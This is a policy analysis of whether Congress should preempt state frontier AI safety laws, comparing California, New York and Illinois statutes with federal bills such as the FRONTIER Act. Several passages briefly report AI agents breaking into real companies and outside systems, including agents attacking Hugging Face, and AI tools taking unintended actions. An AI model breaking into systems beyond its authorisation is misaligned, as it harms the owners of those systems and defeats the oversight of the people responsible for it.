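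Airlines are the best precedent for people who want less regulation. In 1978 Congress removed many federal rules on air fares and routes, and barred states from replacing them with their own. But Bullock points out that Congress left most state aviation law in place. States could still decide who pays for damaged luggage, where people may build near an airport, and whether a pilot may taxi along a public highway. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 was more like a ban on every state law about aeroplanes, because it would have covered nearly all state laws aimed at AI.

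In the car and food cases, the industry accepted a federal rule because it feared many state rules more. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress is most likely to reach such a bargain after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before states become attached to their own laws.

### Conflicting state laws

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has usually overridden state laws on new technology to prevent conflicting rules, to restrain a single state, or to use federal expertise. When they applied these reasons to AI in September 2025, no state had enacted a frontier safety law. They judged that states could plausibly impose conflicting rules on model development but had not yet done so.

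Lawyers who advise companies disagree about whether the laws passed by California, New York and Illinois give companies a common standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have effectively created a national compliance standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden, that Illinois had added to "an emerging patchwork".

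The three state laws do differ. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The frontier laws in California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, while New York's does not. Each state has its own agency, and only Illinois requires audits. But none of the laws forbids something that another requires, so a developer can obey all three with one safety framework, whereas a carmaker facing different emission limits might have to build different engines.

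The number of states with such laws is also an unreliable measure of how far the laws would spread without federal intervention. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier AI bill after the White House intervened. Michigan has a bill that would require audits, as Illinois does. The case for a uniform rule is therefore stronger than it was in 2025, but it still depends mainly on what other states might do next.

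### A state that imposes a bad rule on everyone

Fu and Phillips-Robins think an unusual state law justifies preemption only if it is also badly flawed and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard in practice. Vermont's labelling law met those conditions fairly well, at least according to its critics.

In 2025 the closest equivalent in AI was Colorado's law on discrimination. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems used in decisions about jobs, housing and other important matters. Critics had reasonable objections to it, but no other state had adopted anything as broad.

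Colorado then removed the problem without help from Congress. In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a lighter one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). But companies had already spent two years unsure exactly what the law would require of them.

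The frontier laws come closer to setting a national standard than Colorado's law ever did, but three states agree on most points, so none of them is an outlier. Illinois's audit requirement is the exception because it comes from one state, and it will affect companies whose models people use everywhere. But experts have not reached a consensus against audits as they did against labels on genetically modified food. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have required audits every six months, more often than Illinois does.

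States have also dropped some of their strictest proposals on their own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared frontier AI bills in several states. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. California and New York both considered compulsory outside evaluations and then dropped them. Congress has less reason to restrain an outlier state if states tend to discard extreme rules before they take effect.

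### Expertise that states lack

The argument from expertise was the strongest in 2025 and has since grown stronger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks. CSIS reports that by June 2026, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate models before release.

In July 2026 Bullock argued that a state can't easily supervise the auditors of AI companies, using Illinois as an example. The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but gives the state no explicit power to write more detailed rules. AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete for that business by causing as little trouble as possible. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards for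 their work and take away the licences of those who approved everything.

Congress took a similar approach to nuclear power. After accidents at reactors in Idaho and Michigan in the 1960s, it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Few states could pay for that much specialised supervision.

But expertise is a reason to have a federal rule, and doesn't by itself justify removing state laws. Courts have held that federal law displaces state rules on radiation safety and on how companies build and run nuclear plants, but many other state laws about the plants remain in force. Expertise also helps little if officials don't want to apply it. Bullock noted that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

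People who want federal control to speed up innovation may be disappointed. Critics accuse both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of delaying useful products. If every frontier model needed approval from one federal office, a slow decision would delay its release in all fifty states.

### Overriding only what Congress replaces

Bullock argues that nobody could have sensibly divided authority over electricity five or ten years after its invention. Cities regulated it first, and states began to take over in 1907. Courts then struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines, so in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. If Congress had banned state laws on electricity at the start, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should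 bury their power lines.

Bullock concludes that Congress should first decide what it wants to regulate and then override state laws on that subject. For instance, a federal law that protected whistleblowers and required developers to publish safety frameworks could override state laws on those two matters, but should leave state laws on self-driving cars alone. Congress can also decide that nobody should regulate something, as it did with air fares. Bullock says it should do this deliberately and only for a narrow subject.

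Free-market groups draw a different lesson from the same history. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) calls preemption a "sensible and well-established legal tool". The groups wanted Congress to suspend some state AI laws while it developed a national framework. Preemption is well established, but Congress has normally settled the federal policy first. Bullock warns that suspending state laws first would make a federal framework less likely, because supporters of preemption would already have what they wanted and no reason to bargain.

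It is hard to write a narrow law that courts won't apply broadly. The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock compared this with a Supreme Court case about a California ban on selling certain pig meat. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect did so. By similar reasoning, a court might strike down a state law on how chatbots treat children if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock said swapping the state frontier laws for equivalent federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise", but he thought the draft would probably override much more.

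### The designs available to Congress and the states

Supporters of state laws like a federal floor because it leaves those laws in place. But companies would still have to satisfy the strictest state, so they would have much less reason to support the bill than carmakers had in the 1960s.

A federal ceiling gives companies one rule to follow. It can also suit advocates of regulation if the rule is strong, because it would protect people in states that would never have acted. If the rule is weak, as the one on genetically modified food was, states can't pass stronger ones.

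When Congress bars states from setting stricter rules, it can still let them enforce the federal rule, as it did with nutrition labels. A state attorney general could then sue even if federal officials did nothing. This works best when the rule is precise. Anyone can check whether a food label lists fat content, but two attorneys general might reasonably disagree about whether an AI developer has adequate safeguards against biological weapons.

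An expiry date lets states act again after a fixed time unless Congress renews the ban. Ball's 2025 proposal and the June draft both chose three years. Bullock thought even that might be too long for AI and suggested two, noting that ChatGPT had not existed three years before he wrote. The date pressures companies to negotiate, since they would lose their uniform rule if Congress did nothing. But it also makes the ban less useful to a company planning a data centre that will run for decades.

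The date an override takes effect can matter just as much. The FRONTIER Act, which followed the June draft, has no expiry date and would override state laws immediately. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the private auditors meant to oversee companies under the federal law would take years to set up. Congress could avoid a gap in oversight by keeping the state laws in force until the auditors were ready.

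States can reduce duplication themselves by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule. In Illinois, the emergency management agency lists the federal rules that qualify, and a developer declares which one it will follow, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. A developer that then breaks that rule also breaks Illinois law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). California's clause on incident reports, reproduced by Counsel Stack, accepts a federal rule even if that rule doesn't require companies to report to California.

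This arrangement doesn't need an act of Congress, because the states will also accept suitable federal regulations or guidance. It lets a company follow one rule while the state keeps the power to sue. If a later president withdraws the federal rule, the state law still applies. But companies have to trust each state to recognise the same federal rule, and Illinois won't recognise one that lacks independent audits.

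Suppose Congress turned California's law into a national rule, without audits. The design would determine what happened to the audits in Illinois.

| Design | Illinois's audits | Main cost to supporters of state laws | Main cost to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Continue | Companies have little reason to back the bill | The strictest state still sets the standard |
| Ceiling | End | States can't repair a weak federal rule | A strict federal rule applies everywhere |
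| Ceiling with state enforcement | End | States can sue but can't add duties | States may interpret the rule differently |
| Ceiling for three years | Stop, then can resume | States can't respond to new dangers for three years | Companies can't rely on one rule for long |
| State acceptance of equivalent federal rules | Continue | States may accept a federal rule that officials enforce poorly | Each state decides what is equivalent |

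A federal ceiling with state enforcement and an expiry date would probably be easiest for both sides to accept, provided it was about as strong as the state laws it replaced. Companies would get a uniform rule, and states could still act if federal officials didn't enforce it or Congress didn't update it.

### How far these precedents apply to AI

Fu and Phillips-Robins chose cases in which Congress eventually acted, so their history is a better guide to what preemption looks like than to how often Congress manages it. It has not done so for privacy, for example. Bullock accepts that polarisation has made a series of narrow laws harder to pass than in the twentieth century. He also worries that Congress might pass one good AI law and then not return to the subject for years, leaving the country with rules designed for the models of 2026.

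AI may also change too fast for this gradual method. Electricity had been reaching homes for about fifty years before Congress divided authority over it in 1935. AI models became far better at hacking in about eight months of 2026. If AI kept advancing that much every eight months, a three-year ceiling would span four or five such advances, and the ten-year moratorium first proposed in 2025 would have spanned 15. One remedy is to let an agency update the details. The June draft would require CAISI's director to recommend changes to its main definitions every year from 2028.

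Opponents of state laws can reply, as Ball and Rozenshtein argued, that early rules may do lasting damage. Bullock agrees that regulating a technology too early can lock in mistakes, but he argues that the danger was still hypothetical because the state laws in force when he wrote placed no significant burden on AI developers.

Congress has often learned from accidents. It created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958 after several collisions between military and civilian aircraft, which flew under separate rules. Learning this way is tolerable when each accident does limited harm. AI agents' break-ins at real companies in 2026 gave legislators a similar warning without killing anyone, but a first serious accident involving a biological weapon might kill far more people than a plane crash. That is a reason to regulate AI early, but it doesn't settle whether Congress or the states should do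 it.

Vermont's experience suggests that Congress can override a state quickly when enough members want to. Vermont's two-year delay between passing its law and enforcing it helped. Illinois has left a similar gap. It won't require any developer to have an audit until January 2028, so Congress has about a year before then to decide whether to require audits nationwide or block them.

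## Whether Congress will act

The case for starting with the states assumes that Congress won't soon pass a good law, which has been true so far. In 2025, Congress debated a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. In 2026, it moved on to debating detailed federal rules, so the assumption is now less safe.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a huge budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had only 53 seats.

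Provisions in such a bill have to be mainly about money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium to require states to suspend their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million for broadband. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the idea.

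Cruz then agreed on a narrower version with Senator Blackburn. It would have lasted five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of a person's likeness, but only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn decided this protected too little and moved to delete the whole provision. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against deletion.

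The Senate was less united than the tally suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail, and many Republicans still wanted some kind of preemption.

They tried again that autumn with the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. President Trump called for it to block state AI laws, but Republican leaders left that provision out in December, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported. Some Republicans had wanted a compromise that would let states keep laws protecting children or preventing fraud. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws days after the leaders dropped the provision.

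The White House made some concessions to states in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress. States could keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, decide where companies may build data centres, and set rules for their own use of AI, Biometric Update reported. But Congress would override state laws that imposed "undue burdens", and states could not regulate how companies develop models.

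### The June order and the Great American AI Act

At the start of June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Companies can decline a review, and a later president can cancel the scheme.

Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members from each party. This was the June draft that would have required audits every six months and overridden state laws on model development for three years. It would also have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules. A year of maximum penalties would total $365 million, which is 73% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual sales but less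 than 1% for one with $50 billion.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

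Americans for Responsible Innovation began running advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's support for preemption before the draft was released. Its president, Brad Carson, called the override a "generational mistake". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups opposed it too. Parts of the industry also opposed it, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet of significant federal action.

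Charlie Bullock's assessment for the Institute for Law & AI shows why the draft had trouble finding supporters. He thought it was the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced, but said Congress should not pass it as written. He wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a shorter bill drawn from the June draft. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

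The bill text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes over most of the states' definition of catastrophic risk . It places duties on two sizes of company:

- Large frontier developers are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. They would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did.
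- Very large frontier developers are those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. A federally licensed organisation would also judge whether their precautions were good enough.

The second duty goes further than Illinois's law, under which auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. The bill also addresses Bullock's worry that auditors will compete to be lenient. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

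The standard itself would be hard to apply. Under it, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass. If the chance were 3%, the expected loss would be $30 billion and the model would fail. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of three.

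The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one that a company used only internally. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing. A final order could then last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A company that disobeyed an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

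No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by other means. Under such a law, officials who thought a model posed an imminent catastrophe could not have used improvised controls like those that took Anthropic's Fable off the market in June. They would have had to give reasons and eventually defend them in court.

In return, states would lose their power to regulate developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, which are the core of all three frontier laws. The federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year after the bill became law, so there could be a year with neither set of rules in force. The clause bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and a state might argue that a law already in force isn't new. But critics such as Hashim read the bill as overriding all three laws.

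### Senate talks, a proposed ban and the November plans

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating a separate bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report based on accounts from aides and others familiar with the talks. The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

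This rule would be much stronger than any a state has passed. But the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed going much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also from September, would outlaw AI systems that far exceed human abilities, as well as those with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department of AI. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

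The most important change for the states came on 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, when Trahan proposed revising her approach to let states keep stronger laws. The outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would do the same. Both would make federal standards a minimum, whereas the bill Trahan had cosponsored in July made them a maximum.

| Proposal | Federal rules | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
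|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Suspended most AI laws, at first for ten years | Senate deleted it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Safety frameworks and audits every six months | Overrode laws on model development for three years | Draft; part of it became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Frameworks, audits, licensed assessors, emergency orders | Overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Introduced but not passed |
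| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks, September | Duty of care and power to block models | Overrides state AI laws | No agreed law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Ban on superintelligence and a pause | Not its main subject | Introduced but not passed |
| Trahan's revisions and SAFE AI Act outline, November | Federal minimum | Keep stronger state laws | Proposals |

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. If that happens to the FRONTIER Act, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

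### Why the bills stall

Supporters of federal rules can point to bipartisan interest at almost every stage. In September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The next day, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, announced a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026), but neither appeal produced a law.

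The filibuster is one obstacle to a federal law, because a bill that only one party supports can't normally get 60 votes in the Senate. The parties are also divided internally. Among Republicans, Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, while Hawley wants a vote on some and Thune and Cruz were discussing a power to block models. On the Democratic side, Sanders wants to stop advanced AI development, while Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, talks of regulating responsibly "while also fostering innovation".

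Committees also compete for AI bills. AI affects commerce, national security, crime and employment, so several committees can claim the same bill, and any of them can slow it down. Obernolte chairs the House Science Committee's subcommittee on research and technology, but the FRONTIER Act would send notices of emergency orders to the commerce and judiciary committees, not to the Science Committee.

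Several Democrats want to create a new body to deal with this. Senator Ben Ray Luján called in September for a select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested one again in a letter of 19 November, complaining that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). A select committee could study the whole subject, but it would also add another group of legislators with a claim to it.

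Preemption is the hardest of these problems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the draft over preemption, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

A sponsor who strengthens preemption to win over companies and Republicans therefore risks losing Democrats and safety groups, and weakening it risks the reverse. Trahan has tried both, and her November position should be easier for Democrats to support, but Republicans who want a single national rule have much less reason to vote for it.

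### Money in politics

AI companies and investors have spent heavily on elections as well as lobbying. The largest group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national AI policy and supports candidates from both parties.

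Its main early target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group planned to spend millions on advertisements against him. The spending could deter other state legislators even if it didn't change the result of the race, because few of them could raise enough money to reply.

Advocates of regulation also have money, but they started with less. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both figures predate the main election campaign, so they show the early imbalance and not the final totals.

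Voters were choosing between the parties on prices, the economy and Trump, so the election was not just a contest between these groups. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who had called for an independent agency to police AI companies, won a Senate seat in Michigan, but that doesn't show that the proposal won him votes.

### What voters say they want

Polls show broad support for regulation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which 91% of Americans said the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. In the same poll, 74% said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half said they expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

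Most voters in an October Reuters poll thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted new regulations.

These results make it hard to claim that the public opposes regulation, but they are much weaker evidence of which regulation people want. "Guardrails" could mean a published safety framework, a ban on certain models or rules for children's chatbots, and hardly anyone would object to safety in general. Support might fall if a pollster mentioned a drawback, such as slower medical research. Neither result shows whether people would rather have rules from their state or from Congress.

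Support can also be broad without being strong. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign. Sanders, by contrast, said it had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". Both could be right if voters cared about AI mostly because of electricity bills and data centres, which candidates discussed much more concretely than catastrophic risk.

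### State laws or the events of 2026?

Between 2025 and 2026, proposals in Congress changed from a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to several bills with substantial federal rules. Advocates of state action would like to credit the state laws for this change, but AI systems' behaviour and the elections might have pushed Congress in the same direction anyway.

The content of the bills supports the first explanation. Both House proposals use the states' thresholds for catastrophic risk and require safety frameworks, as California was the first to do. Trahan's office said the June draft would turn the three state laws into federal ones. OpenAI made a similar proposal two days before the draft came out. It called for a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

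The June draft came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before anyone had voted in the midterms, so neither event can explain it. It came a few weeks after the Illinois legislature passed its frontier AI bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

But the White House's change of attitude after Anthropic announced Mythos in April could have helped advance the draft, although Roll Call described the draft as long expected. The states and Congress may also both have copied what companies were already doing. CSIS found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stronger ones failed.

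The second explanation better fits what happened after July. Hawley and Blumenthal's demand for a vote, the appeal by Trahan and Beyer, reports of the Senate talks and Luján's proposal all came in September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. No new state frontier law took effect in those months.

Fears inside the companies added to the pressure in November. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that recent advances had raised doubts about whether future models could be released safely. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona responded by calling for independent examiners inside AI companies. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year.

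The election probably best explains the change on preemption. Trahan cosponsored a federal ceiling on state rules in July, then proposed a floor that states could exceed in November, after her party had won both chambers and needed fewer Republican votes. Pressure from safety groups may have mattered too, but they had campaigned against her since June without getting this result.

State laws seem to have supplied much of the text, while the incidents made the subject urgent and the election gave the states' defenders more bargaining power. This partly supports the claim that state action leads to federal action. The evidence would be stronger if Congress had passed a bill, because legislators can introduce one without expecting it to become law.

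### What January 2027 changes

Democrats will control which bills reach the floor and which witnesses committees call. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security and report cases in which their AI tools had taken unintended actions. They could only ask because they were in the minority, but from January their committee majorities will be able to demand documents and testimony.

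Democrats' plans include independent testing of advanced models and clearer rules on when AI companies are liable for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. A broad moratorium with no federal rules is now very unlikely because it would need Democratic leaders' cooperation.

Catastrophic risk will have to compete with other issues for Congress's time. Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, the expected majority leader, has named the effect of data centres on electricity bills as a priority. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging him for the post and has made AI regulation central to his campaign (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). Van Hollen's plan includes compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a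 joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The contest at least gives both men a reason to promise action.

Passing a law will still require Republican votes. Democrats have won at least 54 Senate seats, and Hickenlooper thought they could hold as many as 56. If all the Democrats vote together, the number of Republican votes they need depends on how they try to pass the law.

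| Route | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | 60 | 4 to 6 | The president can veto it |
| Budget bill | 51 | None | Provisions must mainly concern money, and the president can veto it |
| Part of a bill that Congress must pass | Usually 60 | 4 to 6 | The president would have to veto the whole bill to stop it |
| Overriding a veto | 67 | 11 to 13 | Two thirds of the House must agree as well |

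The third route may be the most promising. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, partly because it left in place a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within days. But members of both parties already supported that bill. If members disagreed about an AI provision, leaders could drop it, as Republicans did with preemption in 2025.

Trump could also sign a bill. His administration has become more concerned about frontier models since April, and he has long wanted to override state AI laws, so he might accept federal safety rules in exchange for a ban on stricter state ones. The FRONTIER Act offered a similar trade before Trahan's November revisions moved away from it. Democrats would have to decide whether a national rule was worth giving up stronger state laws.

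Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis might build enough support for legislation to overcome the president's opposition, and that legislation was much more likely than people expected. Investors seem to have taken the possibility seriously. Technology shares fell sharply after the election, though worries about the cost of data centres also contributed.

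The lower the odds that Congress will act, the longer state laws are likely to be the only ones on frontier safety. If, for illustration, Congress had a 25% chance of enacting a frontier safety law each year, the average wait would be four years, and there would be a 56% chance of no federal law by the end of 2028. If the yearly chance were 60%, the average wait would be less than two years, but there would still be a 16% chance that only states would have such laws when Trump's term ends in January 2029.

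## Whether the state laws reduce the danger

State laws may be the country's only rules on frontier safety for several years, so it matters a lot whether they work. California's legislature first tried to make developers keep their models reasonably safe, but the laws that California, New York and Illinois eventually enacted mainly require developers to describe their safety measures and report some safety incidents.

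### What SB 1047 would have required

Before SB 1047 passed in August 2024, legislators replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard that Ball and Rozenshtein objected to with a duty to take reasonable care. As passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power, as well as some expensive modified versions.

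Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy under its control. It would then have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything except training and testing.

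Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The attorney general could have sued for damages and court orders. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also have been penalized up to 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for a later one.

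Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act. But he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody was using the model in a risky setting.

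Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and puts its main duties only on large companies. His objection about small models also applies to SB 53, but his complaint about strict standards does not, because SB 53 sets almost no standards for how safe a model has to be.

The change followed advice from the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, which recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines in July 2025, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the result "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that pressure from the technology industry weakened the bill and that legislators traded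 away provisions on safety and liability.

SB 53's opening findings still state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law does not require them to do so.

### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. Governor Hochul then proposed replacing it with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025), and legislators agreed after adding a few stronger provisions.

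| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the March 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Train frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" ones to prevent unreasonable risk | Those the company describes in its own framework |
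| Test results | Keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | Publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Available to the attorney general | Not included |

The most important provision the amendments removed was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the June bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a company could have followed its own protocol and still broken the law by releasing such a model. The amended law requires the company to follow its framework and be truthful about the risks.

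The amended text from the New York State Senate also adds a requirement that large developers send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law, and lets that office write rules, including new reporting requirements. That power probably doesn't include banning a model, but it lets New York ask for more information without passing another law.

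### The three laws compared

The entries below come from the texts of the laws. AGORA reproduces the California text, and the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly publish the texts for their states.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
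| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | Same, but must describe their methods "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year for large developers, from 2028 |
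| Whistleblower protection | Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the act | Same staff as California, and any employee who reports a violation in good faith |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except for frameworks and audits |

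All three laws also require developers to produce a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

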